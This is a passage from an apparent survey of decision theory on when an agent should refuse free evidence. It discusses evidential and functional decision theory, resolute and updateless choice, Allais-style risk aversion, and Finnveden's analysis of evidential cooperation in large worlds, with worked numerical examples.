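The tickle defence doesn't help, because John's choice is evidence about his own choice in the other round, and noticing an inclination to pay doesn't give him all the evidence that paying would. A ratifiability requirement would probably help. If he supposes that he pays, his credence in torture is fixed at 86.7%, and keeping the dollar looks better. Isaacs and Levinstein distrust such requirements because they sometimes rule out every option, as in Psychopath Button.

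An evidentialist might reply that 86.7% is the right credence for someone who sees a dim red light and pays, and that she has no other credence to act on. This position is consistent, but it requires her to care about the proportion of red lights that come before torture even when the proportion of prisoners tortured stays the same. She doesn't have to distinguish between such proportions in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxing is associated with more millions however she counts. Torture is the clearest of the four cases in which the fault lies in EDT's valuation of an act. The only unusual credence it stipulates is John's confidence that he makes the same decision each time, and Isaacs and Levinstein say that the case still works if he is less than certain.

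Even so, John would advise himself differently before and after seeing the light. If he had to choose a policy before the first round, then following EDT, he would choose not to pay, because paying at every red light would leave his chance of torture at 50% and cost him $1.09 on average.

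## 2010 to today: deciding by a plan made before learning

John and the agent in Viewcomb can each judge their options before or after the evidence arrives. Beforehand, an agent can compare whole plans, each of which fixes an act for every result she might see. Afterward, she compares only acts, using her new credences. In the bet on Eclipse, the two comparisons give the same result. The bettor would expect to make $15 whether she listened to the tipster and then chose, or left a friend written instructions to bet only if the tipster predicts a win. In Viewcomb, the comparisons give different results, and the agent would do better to leave instructions than to look and then choose.

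In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that an agent gains by making her act depend on how the world is, and that looking first is worthwhile only when it lets her do this. They give two examples in which it doesn't. Neither involves a predictor or a symptomatic act, so the problem they find is not unique to EDT.

### A glance at an unmarked clock

A clock has one hand and no markings. The hand is equally likely to point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can judge its position only to within one step, so if it points at 53, she learns that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two bets cost 60 cents each. ODD pays $1 if the hand points at an odd number, and EVEN pays $1 if it points at an even one.

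Without looking, she values each bet at 50 − 60 = −10 cents, so she buys neither. Suppose she looks and the hand is at 53. Her evidence leaves three positions open, two of them even, so her credence in an even number rises to two thirds. She now values EVEN at about 7 cents, so she buys it and loses 60 cents. If the hand is at an even number, she buys ODD and loses 60 cents in the same way. She knows all this beforehand, so she should refuse to look and should be willing to pay up to 60 cents to keep the clock covered.

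If she knew that her evidence was "51, 52 or 53", it seems that she could correct the mistake. Only a hand at 52 produces that evidence, so she could work out where the hand is. But a glance surely can't tell her the position so exactly. Ahmed and Salow therefore adopt the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that someone can have a piece of evidence without knowing that she has it. With the hand at 52, she can't rule out 53, where her evidence would have been different, so she doesn't know what her evidence is.

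Good's proof doesn't apply to her because it requires the possible results of an observation to be mutually exclusive. Hers overlap, since "51, 52 or 53" and "52, 53 or 54" are both true when the hand is at 52 or 53.

Some philosophers will object that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is disputed, and that a supposedly obvious principle shouldn't depend on how the dispute turns out. Another objection is that an agent can't act on a credence she doesn't know she has. They answer that a dog can act rationally on a belief without knowing that it has one. In an old story, a dog chasing its quarry reaches a place where three paths meet, smells nothing on two of them, and runs down the third.

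They also change the example so that she always knows which bet she will prefer. When the hand is at an odd number, the clock now stays in view slightly longer, long enough for her to identify the position exactly, but she can't tell that she had the extra time. Her credence in an odd number will then be either 1 or two thirds, and she will buy ODD either way. Before she looks, she has a 50% chance of gaining 40 cents from that purchase and a 50% chance of losing 60, so she still expects to lose 10 cents by looking.

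Her exact credences matter more than these replies suggest. If a glance left her 80% confident of the true position and 10% confident of each neighbour, she would buy the winning bet and looking would help her. The example works only if the bets are suitably priced and her credence in each neighbour is above 25%. Ahmed and Salow point out that her track record could justify such credences, for instance if her guesses at a glance have been right one time in three and never wrong by more than one step.

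### Evidence and aversion to risk

The other example comes from a pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. A fair lottery picks a number from 1 to 100, and a person faces two separate choices, one between W and X and one between Y and Z.

| | Number is 1 | Number is 2 to 11 | Number is 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| X | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
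| Y | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Z | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer W to X and Z to Y. Nobody who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences, because W differs from X in exactly the way that Y differs from Z.

Now suppose that before each choice she can find out for free whether the number is above 11. If it is, her two options pay the same. If it isn't, W and Y become the same gamble, and X and Z both become a certain million. She will then favour the gamble in both choices or the certain million in both, unless she is indifferent. So in at least one of the choices she should refuse the evidence, because it may lead her to take the option she now likes less and can't lead her to a better one.

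The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory, risk-weighted expected utility, that allows such preferences. The agent starts with the worst outcome of a gamble and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might use the square of the probability. Suppose she does, and that her utility is 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million:

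W: 0.10² × 2 = 0.0200

X: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

Y: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901

Z: 1

She prefers W to X and Z to Y, like most people. If she learns that the number is at most 11, the gamble has a 10 in 11 chance of paying $5 million. That is worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 to her, more than the 1 that a guaranteed $1 million is worth to her, so she will gamble. If she looks before choosing between Y and Z, she will end up with what Y pays in every case. Because she prefers Z to Y, she refuses to look.

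Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) traces such refusals to the risk that evidence will mislead, when the chance that it won't does not make up for that risk. If the number in the lottery is 1, the news that it is at most 11 is true but costs her a million dollars. By Good's theorem, the possible gains make up for this risk if an agent maximizes expected utility, but they may not if she gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

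Buchak suggested that refusing free evidence still seems odd, even when it is sensible in practice, because it is a fault from the point of view of forming accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that she can't use this explanation, because if her kind of caution is rational, then avoiding evidence can sometimes be commendable even for someone who cares only about accuracy.

Critics of such preferences point out that a bookmaker could charge this agent for keeping her ignorant. Ahmed and Salow list several replies without endorsing them. One is that she never really had the option of getting Z for free after looking, since she knew she would choose Y. Another is that rationality applies to a person at each moment, so her earlier and later selves can each choose sensibly and still do badly together, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A follower of EDT who pays to avoid the light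 in Newcomb Coin Toss could give the same replies.

### A larger menu

Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle, Conditionality, to replace Good's theorem. It requires a rational agent to make her act depend on the true answer to any question, whenever she can do so freely. Suppose she is going to bet on heads or tails, and she can make her bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow. Her menu grows from two options to four:

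- heads whatever the weather
- tails whatever the weather
- heads if it rains and tails if it doesn't
- tails if it rains and heads if it doesn't

The first two are her original options. Conditionality holds because the larger menu includes everything on the smaller one, so its best option can't be worse. This proof requires only that she rank the options consistently, so it also covers people with Allais's preferences.

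She doesn't need to learn the answer. Ahmed and Salow imagine a computer that detects what a coin is made of and bets accordingly, while the bettor never finds out. The possible answers must be mutually exclusive and cover every case, or her instructions may be impossible to follow. For example, she might resolve to buy a car if it is Japanese and not to buy it if it has four-wheel drive. She can't follow both instructions if the seller offers her a Toyota Land Cruiser, which is Japanese and has four-wheel drive.

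Good's theorem follows from Conditionality if every observation completely answers some question, and if learning the answer and then choosing leads to the same result as choosing from the larger menu. The clock is a counterexample to the first condition, and Allais's preferences are one to the second. On the larger menu, the cautious agent would pick "Z whatever the number", but she takes Y once she learns that the number is at most 11.

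Ahmed and Salow don't discuss Viewcomb, but we can extend their distinction to it. The larger menu there includes the plan "one-box whatever I see". If the predictor is just as accurate about people who adopt plans, EDT rates this plan exactly as highly as one-boxing without looking. The agent could safely let a machine look into the box and carry out the plan for her. But if she looks herself, she will update on what she sees and abandon the plan.

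The medical test works differently. Suppose a laboratory offers to test the woman's blood and treat her automatically if she is ill, so that she has nothing left to decide. If signing up raises her credence in illness to 40%, as taking the test did, EDT again recommends refusing, so EDT can violate Conditionality itself. The proof assumes that "go untreated whatever the result" is as good as simply going untreated. That is true for Ahmed and Salow because they define an act by what the agent gets in each state. But EDT would value signing up and then going untreated at −40, compared with −10 for simply going untreated, because signing up is a sign of illness.

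### Agents that can keep to a plan

A resolute agent has no use for the machine, because she can look for herself and still do what she planned. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* uses this idea to build a replacement for Good's theorem. If an agent is certain that she will follow whichever available plan she rated best before gathering evidence, she should prefer more informative evidence to less informative whenever both are free. Having no evidence counts as the least informative case.

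The argument again compares a larger menu with a smaller one. Suppose someone can check a weather forecast that is right 90% of the time or one that is right 80% of the time. With the 80% forecast, she can arrange to carry an umbrella on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. She can do the same with the 90% forecast by following it with probability 7/8 and otherwise doing the opposite. On rainy days she will then have her umbrella with probability 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. But the 80% forecast doesn't allow her to carry it on 90% of rainy days and only 10% of dry ones. In general, one source is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second, but not the reverse. The more informative source then allows every plan that the other does.

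Ye's principle requires an orderly ranking of plans, so that an acceptable option stays acceptable when other options are removed. It also requires that gathering the evidence not change the value of any act's outcome. The agent doesn't have to maximize expected utility, or even update her credences rationally. Ye sets aside cases in which acts and states depend on each other, so the principle doesn't directly apply to Viewcomb or the medical test.

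The principle does apply to the clock and the lottery. The cautious agent can look and still take Z. The person in front of the clock can look and buy neither bet, but she would do even better by planning in advance to buy the bet that her updated credences do not favour. Ye considers a version with four positions, in which she responds to her actual evidence 80% of the time and otherwise as if the hand were at one of the neighbouring positions. On average, she gains 20 cents by following this plan and loses 40 cents by buying the bet that her updated credences favour.

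If an agent plans to bet against her own credences, something seems to be wrong with those credences. Ye blames conditionalization and mentions an alternative rule proposed by Gallow. Under this rule, an agent who updates on e conditionalizes on the fact that she is updating on e, which rules out more possibilities than e alone. Her later choices then match her best earlier plan without any special resolve. The clock example may therefore be more an argument against conditionalizing on inexact evidence than an argument for ignorance.

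Ye thinks Conditionality is too weak because an agent can satisfy it even if she decides at once, by saying that her act depends on whether a double-headed coin would land heads. This criticism seems hasty, since Conditionality covers any question whose answer the agent can freely use, including informative questions. Ye makes a stronger point in saying that Conditionality offers no guidance about evidence that doesn't completely answer any question, such as a glance at the clock.

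Philosophers disagree about whether rational agents are resolute, and Ye takes no side. It is odd to think that the best plan is to do A if C happens, and then not do A after seeing C happen. But a resolute agent sometimes has to do something she would now prefer not to do. Following Buchak, Ye suggests that the disagreement may reflect two ways of thinking about a person, as one agent who lasts over time or as a series of momentary agents with separate interests.

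### Acting on a plan one never made

Resolute choice requires the agent to have made a plan. An updateless agent doesn't need to have thought about the matter in advance, since it works out which policy its earlier credences would have rated best and follows that policy now. An updateless agent that uses EDT's weights assigns each policy f the value:

V(f) = Σ_e p(e | f) · V(f and e)

If an updating agent looks at the information, it picks the best act for each result separately. An updateless agent picks a whole policy, so it takes into account what choosing that policy indicates about which result it will see.

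In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend a related theory and mention Wei Dai and Meacham among those who had explored similar ideas. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats an agent's decision procedure as a fixed mathematical function, and the agent chooses as if everything that depends on its output would change with it. If two calculators are working out the same sum, their correct answers can't differ. Likewise, an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem assumes that an accurate forecast of her choice would change if her choice did, so she takes one box. The gene in the smoking case doesn't compute or predict her decision, so she holds it fixed and smokes.

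The theory differs most from both EDT and CDT in a variant of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if he forecast that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose he is right 99% of the time, and that she will take both boxes if the second one is empty. Her two policies for what to do when it is full are worth:

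Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

Take both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An agent that follows EDT or CDT and updates on seeing the full box will take both boxes, as in Viewcomb. The predictor can foresee this, so the agent will usually find the second box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor foresaw the blindfold and predicted what the agent would do while wearing it, the agent would face the ordinary Newcomb's problem and could expect $990,000 from one-boxing.

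An FDT agent takes only the second box, even though she can see the million in it. She reasons that if her decision procedure's output on seeing a full box were to take both, she would probably have seen an empty one. An updateless agent that uses EDT's weights also leaves the $1,000, because that policy has the higher value.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. He can't enforce the payment, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Once she is safe, paying gains her nothing according to either EDT or CDT, so a follower of either theory can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her behind. Many people think she should pay but would take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two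 problems have the same structure and that people should treat them alike.

### A letter about termites

Agents that decide by policy don't always favour the act that brings good news. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with the XOR blackmail problem. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter from him. He sends the letter in exactly two cases: there are no termites and she would pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she wouldn't pay. The letter explains all this.

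Suppose that the predictor never makes a mistake and that the risk of termites is 1%.

| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | Letter comes, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | No letter, loses $0 | Letter comes, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Once she has the letter, she knows she has no termites if she pays and has them if she doesn't. An updating agent that follows EDT compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, so she pays. But a policy of paying doesn't protect her house, since the risk of termites is 1% whether her policy is to pay or to refuse. The policy of paying only means that she gets the letter when the house is sound.

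If she foresees that she would pay, she should be willing to spend up to $990 to avoid opening the letter. She would have to arrange this before she knows whether the letter has come, for instance by having someone else sort her post, because recognizing the envelope on her doormat would already give her the evidence she wanted to avoid.

Like the light in Newcomb Coin Toss, the letter depends on both the state and a forecast of her act, so her act becomes evidence about the state only after she has seen the letter. The tickle defence fails because, however well she knows her own motives, the letter implies that she will pay only if she has no termites. EDT uses that connection as long as she considers both paying and refusing possible.

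CDT, FDT and updateless versions of EDT all recommend refusing to pay. A one-boxer can therefore accept that EDT goes wrong here without giving up the million in Newcomb's problem. By her earlier credences, a policy of one-boxing makes the million more likely, but a policy of paying doesn't change the probability of termites. John's policy in Torture is like paying the predictor, because it changes how often he sees red but not how often the kidnappers torture him.

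Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT never assigns negative value to information, because an FDT agent always acts as she would have committed herself to act. For agents that follow policies, the argument from larger menus gives a precise condition under which looking can't hurt. Let A* be the act that is best without looking. An agent who looks can still follow the policy of doing A* whatever she sees. If that policy is worth as much as doing A* without looking, the best policy that involves looking is worth at least as much.

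If the predictor is just as accurate about people who look, Viewcomb meets the condition, so an updateless agent doesn't mind looking. The medical test doesn't meet it under EDT's weights, because taking the test is a bad sign whatever the woman does afterwards. An updateless agent that uses those weights will still refuse the test. FDT recommends taking the test, as CDT does, because her illness doesn't depend on the output of her decision procedure.

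### What deciding by plan costs

An agent who keeps to a plan may have to accept a loss she can see. In front of two full boxes, an FDT agent leaves $1,000 she could take without losing the million. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that 99 out of 100 agents inclined to take the $1,000 in that situation never face it, because they find the second box empty. They also argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act in advance, it is rational to act as though one had.

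Critics can agree that it pays to be the kind of agent who leaves the $1,000 but deny that leaving it is rational once the box is full. If someone offered a prize for believing that Paris is in Ohio, it might be rational to acquire the belief, but the belief would still be mistaken. Part of this disagreement may be about how to use the word "rational". The rest is about whether to take the $1,000. People who accept one-boxing when they can't see the million disagree about whether to one-box when they can.

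The loss is clearer in counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives a woman $1,000,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid him $1,000 on tails. If it lands tails, he asks her for the $1,000. With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500 before the toss. But she pays only when she knows that the coin has landed tails, and then she gets nothing in return.

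It is also unclear which earlier credences should govern. Suppose the predictor uses some distant digit of pi instead of a coin, paying out if it is even and asking for money if it is odd. Someone who has not calculated the digit will think paying is a good policy, while someone who knows that it is odd will think paying wastes $1,000. The woman may have calculated the digit years before she heard of the predictor. To apply the policy view, she would then have to imagine credences she never had, those of someone who knows about the offer but not the digit. She could instead use her credences from before she knew the digit, but those may have been worse in many other ways, and she has no reason to base her decisions on what she believed as a child.

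This difficulty doesn't arise in Viewcomb and XOR blackmail if the agent knows the set-up in advance, because the moment before she looks in the box or opens the letter is a natural place to start. FDT has an additional problem. Its advice depends on which facts would vary with a decision procedure's output, but a fixed procedure can give only one output for a given input, so the agent has to reason about what would be true if a mathematical fact were different. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for this, and they call working out such dependencies "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

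Finally, keeping to a plan doesn't protect an agent from people who respond to her having the evidence. In a variant of Viewcomb, the predictor is still right 60% of the time but fills the opaque box only if he forecasts that the agent will take it alone without looking. She can expect $600,000 if she takes only that box without looking, but $400,000 if she looks first. No plan for what to do after looking makes up the difference. Looking is still free in the sense defined earlier, because it doesn't alter the contents of the box. An FDT agent also refuses to look, since the forecast depends on the output of her decision procedure. The claim that FDT never assigns negative value to information therefore needs an exception for predictors who reward ignorance.

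Ordinary people can do the same without making any forecast. A bank robber may spare a clerk who keeps her eyes shut but attack her if she sees his face. The definition of free evidence excludes this case because her looking causes the attack. A policy of never identifying him would make looking safe only if he knew she would keep to it.

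## Since 2017: when agents with similar reasoning want evidence about each other

The prisoner who was 80% confident that her partner would choose as she did had no predictor to rely on, only her belief that they reasoned alike, which could be wrong. If she could learn more about how her partner thinks before deciding, should she? Unlike the evidence in Viewcomb, which concerned the contents of a box, this evidence concerns how much she can infer about her partner's choice from her own.

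### Cooperation without contact

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) adapts a game from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must answer C or D without contacting the others. Answering C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while answering D gives the player $5. According to the letter, Hofstadter picked the players because they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one. Each player cares only about her own money.

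If everyone answers C, they get $38 each, and if everyone answers D, they get $5 each. But whatever the other 19 do, a player gets $5 more by answering D, so CDT recommends D. Suppose her credence that any given other player answers C is higher by d if she answers C than if she answers D. Under EDT, C is then worth 38d − 5 dollars more than D, so she should answer C if d is above about 0.13.

Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality. Oesterheld thinks it has few implications for dealings between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. He applies it instead to a universe, or a collection of universes, large enough to contain many agents who reason much like humans but whom no human can ever contact. Researchers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

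In his example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world where little suffering remains. She could reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or build a society full of art, science and happy lives, which is worth 100 to distant agents who care about those things. A distant agent who cares about art may live in a world that has plenty of art and a great deal of suffering she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, the first agent's decision to help is evidence that agents like the second will help too, even though neither will ever see what the other did.

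Oesterheld argues that an agent has reason to help even those who can't help her back, because her choice may correlate with the choices of agents who can help her but whom she can't help.

### Influence as a difference between two credences

All of this depends on how strongly the agents' choices are linked, which they usually won't know. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden works out when they would give something up to learn more. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of research on ECL lists his essay under 2023.

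Suppose Alice can do x or y, and x′ is the act of Bob's that corresponds to x. Finnveden defines Alice's acausal influence on Bob as the difference between two of her conditional credences:

d(B | A) = p(Bob does x′ | Alice does x) − p(Bob does x′ | Alice does y)

For the prisoner, this is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If she were instead 90% confident that her partner would stay silent whatever she did, her influence would be zero, because her choice would give her no evidence about his. Since the credences are Alice's, she may think she has a lot of influence on Bob when Bob thinks he has very little on her.

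Similarity is only one way for agents to cooperate acausally. Bob might also predict what Alice will do and cooperate because he expects her to. Finnveden excludes this with what he calls the "no prediction" assumption. By Alice's credences, nothing she does is evidence about what Bob will observe, except for his own choice and whatever that choice causes. For every other observation O:

p(Bob observes O | Alice does x) = p(Bob observes O | Alice does y)

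Newcomb's predictor violates the no-prediction assumption, and so would a Bob who could watch Alice choose. Finnveden expects that his conclusions would need many more qualifications without this assumption. He also assumes that the agents' choices correlate only because the agents may be reasoning in similar ways.

The assumption removes the reason for refusing evidence in Viewcomb. If Bob could read the same test as Alice, her decision to read it can't indicate what the test will show. But her decision can still indicate that Bob will read it too, which matters when there are three agents.

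### Two people and one test

Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and neither will see what the other does. Each can first buy the result of a test, which will be the same for both. Each has an influence of 0.5 on the other if the result is "true" and 0.1 if it is "false". They agree that the two results are equally likely.

When Alice considers paying, she compares her dollar with the extra money that her paying leads her to expect from Bob. After "true", paying is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. After "false", it is worth 0.1 × $3 − $1 = −$0.70. So her options have these values, compared with doing nothing:

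Pay regardless: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × (−0.70) = −$0.10

Buy the test and pay only on "true": 0.5 × 0.50 = $0.25, less the price of the test

Both agents keep their money if no test is available, but if a test costs less than 25 cents, both buy it and then pay the dollar if it reads "true". The test has no value under CDT, because there the only effect of paying that counts is the loss of a dollar, however similar the two agents are.

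Paying is worthwhile if Alice's influence is above one third. Before the test it averages 0.3, so she wouldn't pay without more information. Like the tip about a horse, the test is useful because one of its results would change what she does.

The test's value depends on what she would do without it. If she is 90% confident that the test will read "true", paying Bob without testing is worth $0.38, and the test would only save her from wasting a dollar in the other 10% of cases. She should then pay no more than 7 cents for it. If the test could only show an influence of 0.4 or 0.5, she would pay Bob either way and the test would be worthless. Finnveden proves that in symmetric cases like this one, agents will always buy a sufficiently cheap test if one result would make the deal worthwhile and the other would not.

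### A circle of three

Influence doesn't have to run both ways. Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol seated in a circle, each of whom can pay to send money to the person on their right. Before deciding, each learns whether that person paid. Alice then knows a lot about what the person on her right did, so her own choice adds little evidence about it. She knows nothing yet about the person on her left, who reasons as she does, so her choice still tells her something about him. Each of them therefore has more influence on the left than on the right, and nobody has made a mistake. (This story breaks the no-prediction assumption, since people see each other's choices, but it explains how unequal influence can arise.)

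In the main example, Finnveden stipulates that Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob has 0.5 on Carol and Carol has 0.5 on Alice, with no influence in the other direction. Each of them can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others.

Alice does better to send her dollar to Carol, who can influence her, than to Bob, even though Bob is the one she can influence. If she helps Carol, Bob's counterpart to that act is to help the person who can influence him, who is Alice. Helping Carol is therefore worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to Alice, although she has no influence on Carol. If she helps Bob instead, his counterpart to that act is to help the person he can influence, who is Carol. Alice would then be paying a dollar for evidence that Carol will get $3, which is worth nothing to her.

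The reasoning works only if the influence runs in a circle or, Finnveden adds, along an infinite line of agents who can each influence the next. If Carol could influence no one, she would have no reason to pay. Bob, who can influence only Carol, would then gain nothing by paying, so Alice would have no reason to pay either. Finnveden compares this with Oesterheld's work on agents who can benefit others without being able to benefit each other, where the same two patterns appear.

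### Which test should Alice buy?

Now suppose that an influence of 0.5 means that each agent is unsure whether the influence is total (1) or absent (0). Three tests can resolve this uncertainty. Test a shows whether Alice's influence on Bob is 1 or 0, test b shows the same for Bob's influence on Carol, and test c for Carol's influence on Alice. Each test's two results are equally likely, the tests are independent, and anyone can buy any of them for $0.10. Each agent commits at the start to a rule for which tests to buy and what to do after each result.

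| Alice's rule | What she expects to pay | What following it leads her to expect from Bob | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to Carol regardless | $1.00 | 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Send to Carol only if Alice can influence Bob (test a) | $0.10 + $0.50 | 0.5 × 0.5 × $3 = $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Send to Carol only if Carol can influence Alice (test c) | $0.10 + $0.50 | 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 | $0.90 |

Alice helps Carol only because of what this indicates about Bob, so if she has no influence on Bob, she would be wasting her dollar. Test a would let her avoid this by helping only if it shows that she has influence. If Bob's behaviour stayed the same when she bought the test, this rule would be worth $0.90. But to the extent that Bob follows her, he will adopt the same rule and send her money only if test b shows that he can influence Carol. This halves the money Alice expects to receive, even though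 she doesn't care whether he can influence Carol. On average, she saves 50 cents and loses 75, and she has also paid for the test.

If Alice uses test c, Bob's corresponding rule is to help her only if test a shows that she can influence him. This costs her none of the money that her choice could bring her, because whenever test a would read "false", Bob's behaviour doesn't depend on hers anyway. She also keeps her own dollar half the time. Using both tests, and helping Carol only if both read "true", would be worth just $0.30, because Bob would then also require a favourable result about Carol.

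The value of test a falls because it violates the second condition in Schwarz's version of Good's theorem, which requires an act to have the same prospects whether or not the agent has looked. The condition fails because Alice's looking is evidence that Bob will look. Since Alice can commit to a rule, she could look at a free copy of test a and ignore the result, so it couldn't hurt her. But she has no reason to pay for it. This problem doesn't arise in the two-person game, where a single test shows both people's influence, so Bob's condition for paying holds exactly when Alice's does.

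The values in the table measure only the money that Alice's choice gives her evidence of receiving, not the total she will end up with. If all three send money regardless, each makes $2. If all three use the test that Alice prefers, they average $0.90, because half the time each keeps a dollar that would have given someone else $3. Alice still prefers the test, since she can't count on the others to send money regardless. So finding out that they are not connected can make a group of such agents poorer, even though each of them is right, by EDT's standards, to find out.

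### Helping those who can influence you

Finnveden generalizes from this case. If several people might be able to influence Alice, she should try to settle which of them can, and favour those people. If she can get only weak evidence, she should slightly raise or lower the bar for helping each of them. She has no reason to find out whom she can influence, unless this also bears on something else, such as who can influence her.

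Finnveden finds this conclusion "quite wild". It seems to suggest that an agent should decide how much to care about cooperation based on its first impression of how much influence it has, and never think about the question again. He doubts that this is quite right, but he thinks it is closer to the truth than he expected. He is somewhat reassured by the two-person game, because agents in that game do check whether their influence is large enough.

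The result also depends on excluding cases that involve prediction. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent will pay to see the predictor's track record, which is evidence about her own influence. This evidence is useful to her because the predictor doesn't respond by looking for evidence about his influence on someone else.

Finnveden explains the result by analogy with a market. Alice's influence on Bob is like a desire to buy what he sells, because the more influence she has on him, the more his choices matter to her. Traders who are unsure how useful various goods would be to them can investigate. This benefits everyone by helping the goods reach the people who value them most. It also changes the market value of what each trader has to offer, but that only redistributes wealth, and risk-averse traders would rather avoid it. Alice therefore wants to know who values her goods, so that she can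 serve the right customers. She doesn't need to know which goods she would value most herself, as long as their suppliers know.

### Why tests don't wear influence away

Finnveden argues that under the no-prediction assumption, evidence may raise or lower an agent's estimate of its influence but can't be expected to lower it on average. If learning more always lowered these estimates, an agent who investigated would end up helping no one.

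Suppose Alice is considering test c, which concerns Carol's influence on her. Let p stand for Carol's initial credences, x and y for helping and not helping by Carol, and x′ for Alice's counterpart to x. Carol's initial influence is:

d = p(x′ | x) − p(x′ | y)

Each of these terms is an average over the possible results e of the test:

d = Σ_e p(e | x) · p(x′ | x and e) − Σ_e p(e | y) · p(x′ | y and e)

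Once Alice has seen the result, she will estimate Carol's influence by using Carol's credences conditional on that result. On average, her estimate will be:

Σ_e p(e) · [p(x′ | x and e) − p(x′ | y and e)]

The two expressions are equal if p(e | x) and p(e | y) both equal p(e), that is, if Carol's choice is no evidence about the test result. The no-prediction assumption guarantees this. In the two-person game, for example, the average influence after the test is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3, the same as each person's influence before it.

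The assumption thus excludes by definition the cases in which EDT violates Arntzenius's Weak Desire Reflection.

The exception is evidence about Alice's own choice. Suppose Carol is 75% confident that Alice will help if Carol helps and 25% confident if Carol doesn't, so her influence is the difference, 0.5. If Alice decides to help and then adds this fact to Carol's credences, both become 1. If she decides not to help, both become 0. Either way, the difference is zero. The proof fails here because Carol's choice is evidence about Alice's choice, and Carol's influence consists of this evidential link.

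If Alice treated her own decision as evidence about whether Carol could influence it, she would always conclude that Carol couldn't. Agents who all reasoned this way would have no motive to help one another. Alice would have the same problem if she used anything her choice causes as evidence, such as a missing dollar in her wallet. Finnveden guesses that, under the no-prediction assumption, she can safely use any other evidence to estimate Carol's influence. His proof partly supports this guess by showing that such evidence won't systematically lead Alice to neglect Carol. Whether a particular test is worth running still depends on what she and the others would do with the result.

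### When the agents start with different credences

Suppose that in the two-person game Alice thinks the test has a 10% chance of reading "true", while Bob still thinks the chance is 50%. If both buy the test and pay only when it reads "true", this is worth 0.1 × $0.50 = $0.05 to Alice and $0.25 to Bob, before subtracting the price of the test. Buying the test is therefore still worthwhile for both of them if it costs less than 5 cents.

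If the test costs 10 cents, only Bob seems to have a reason to buy it. But he gains from buying it only if his decision is evidence that Alice will buy it too, and she would lose by buying it. Finnveden thinks it would then be wrong to treat their decisions to buy the test as counterparts, so Bob has no reason to buy it either.

Their disagreement also allows a stranger arrangement, in which Alice pays Bob on "true" and Bob pays Alice on "false". Suppose these rules count as counterparts. Alice expects to pay 10 cents on average. She has an influence of only 0.1 when the test reads "false", but she is 90% confident that it will, so she expects 0.9 × 0.1 × $3 = $0.27 in return. The arrangement is worth $0.17 to her, more than three times as much as the ordinary deal. Bob values both arrangements at $0.25. If he were 60% confident of "true", he would value the new arrangement at $0.50 and the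 ordinary deal at $0.30, so he would also prefer the new one.

In effect, Alice and Bob are betting on the test, and at least one of them must have a poor estimate of how it will turn out. Finnveden regards this as an ordinary feature of betting, since people who like to bet and have wrong beliefs will lose money on any subject. He also suspects that this can happen only if Alice and Bob have different priors, meaning the credences they had before seeing any evidence. Robert Aumann proved that agents with the same priors can't knowingly go on disagreeing just because they have seen different evidence.

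### Why relative influence matters in a large world

So far, each agent has considered only one act of her own and the responses of one or two others. In the large worlds Oesterheld is interested in, each agent's choice is also evidence about what many agents who share her goals will do, and this changes which evidence she should want.

Finnveden's companion essay *Asymmetric ECL* gives a condition for a deal between two agents when at least one of them can adjust how much help to give. A deal that both should accept exists if the product of four numbers is greater than 1: each agent's influence on the other, and the good each can do the other per unit of sacrifice. For example, if each has an influence of 0.5, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any sum to Alice, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25. If Alice pays the $1 and Bob transfers $2.33, each expects to gain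 about 17 cents.

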